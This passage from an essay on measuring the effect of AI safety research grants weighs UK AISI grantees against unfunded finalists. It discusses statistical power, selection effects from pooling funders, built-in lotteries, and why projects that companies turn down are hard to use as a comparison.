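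Comparing grantees with unfunded finalists would leave out part of the programme's effect. The unfunded finalists also had four weeks of help with their plans, which may have improved their work. According to UK AISI, grantees can get computing, advice from the institute's researchers and investment from private funders. A difference between the groups would therefore show the combined effect of the grant and this other support.

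The small number of finalists is a greater problem. Suppose 5% of the funded projects and 2.5% of the others lead to a major success. If the groups were otherwise alike, the programme would have doubled the success rate, but an overseer would expect only about three successes among the 60 funded projects and one among the 41 others. If the grants made no difference and four finalists succeeded anyway, there would be a 46% chance that at least three of them were in the funded group.

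Some measures would be far more informative. The table gives the chance that each difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Measure | 60 funded projects | 41 unfunded projects | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major success | 5% | 2.5% | Under 5% |
| Papers per year | 5.9 | 4.9 | About 10% |
| Blind expert rating out of 10 | 6 | 5 | About 70% |
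| Team carried out the proposed project | 90% | 50% | Over 95% |

The row on papers assumes that teams vary as much as the Swiss researchers, who averaged 4.9 articles a year with a standard deviation of 7.2. Adjusting for each team's field and earlier output would reduce the variation, but probably not enough to make paper counts a good test with so few teams.

Expert ratings give a better chance of finding a significant difference because every project contributes information, not just the few that succeed. The table assumes a standard deviation of two points for the ratings. If the grants raised the average by half a point instead of one, the chance of a significant difference would fall to about 23%.

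Raters shouldn't know which teams won funding, since people tend to think more highly of work that a respected funder has chosen. UK AISI would have to remove acknowledgements and funders' names from the papers, and some raters would recognise the projects anyway. Teams that abandoned their projects would need a rating as well. If only the best unfunded teams finished something, leaving out the others would make the unfunded group look too good.

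The simplest useful step would be for UK AISI to ask the 41 unfunded teams whether they did the research anyway. If most did, the grants probably changed little, even if the funded projects turn out to be impressive. If few did, UK AISI could be fairly confident that it had caused research to happen, though not that the research was valuable. It could ask within two years, long before anyone knows which projects were major successes.

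### Pooling rounds and funders

An overseer would need about 900 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 5% and 2.5%. The Alignment Project would have to run about 17 rounds of the same size to reach that number. Even a second round looks unlikely for now, so the extra projects would have to come from other funders.

Simply pooling different funders' finalists could create a new selection effect. Suppose one funder supports 80 of 100 strong finalists, who each have a 10% chance of a major success with or without a grant. Another supports 20 of 100 weaker finalists, who each have a 2% chance either way. Neither funder makes any difference, but in the combined figures 8.4% of funded projects succeed, compared with 3.6% of unfunded ones.

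An overseer can avoid this by comparing funded and rejected applicants within each funder's round and then averaging the differences. The funders would also have to agree on what counts as a major success and follow every project for the same length of time. Ideally, before announcing any decisions, they would ask applicants for permission to contact them later, because people who have just been rejected have little reason to answer a survey.

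Funders could also build a small lottery into each round. With 100 finalists and 60 grants, a funder might support the best 40, reject the weakest 20 and draw lots for the other 20 grants among the 40 in the middle. Ten such rounds would produce 200 winners and 200 losers chosen by chance, too few to detect a doubling of rare successes reliably but enough for a good test of expert ratings.

Coefficient Giving would be harder to include, because when it recruits founders there are no rejected applicants to follow. It could still keep a list of the people and ideas it seriously considered, and check later what became of them.

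### Projects that companies turn down

All of these methods need a record of who was not funded. Even public funders often restrict access to rejected proposals, and Schweiger and colleagues say that some studies of peer review are statistically flawed because they cover only accepted proposals. An AI company may have no record of the projects it rejected, because a manager might turn down a researcher's idea in a meeting before anyone has written a proposal. No public study appears to have compared an AI company's safety projects with those it turned down.

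Outsiders usually can't tell how many projects a company tried. Suppose it publishes four successful safety projects and says nothing about its failures. The public record would look the same whether the company had started five projects or 200, although four successes out of five would be far more impressive.

A full list of rejected projects would be less useful for evaluating a company's programme than it is for a public fund. A university team that loses a competition may continue the project slowly or find another funder. When a company rejects a project, the researchers who proposed it usually work on something else for the same company. Their later results belong to the programme that rejected them, so the researchers can't serve as an unfunded comparison group.

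If company researchers produce more than university researchers, the reason might be that the company hired people with excellent records, or that it gave them computing power and early access to new models. Comparing the same people's output before and after they join or leave a company would partly allow for differences in ability. But people choose when to move, and someone may leave because a project is failing or because another organisation has offered to fund a promising idea.

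A company could run a better test itself. When several equally promising safety projects need the same computing time, managers could draw lots and record what happened to the projects that lost. They would learn whether the extra computing time improved the research, though not the value of the whole programme.

One company would probably have too few comparable projects to learn much quickly. Several companies could pool their records through an outside reviewer, but each would have to let that reviewer see research it had chosen to keep secret.
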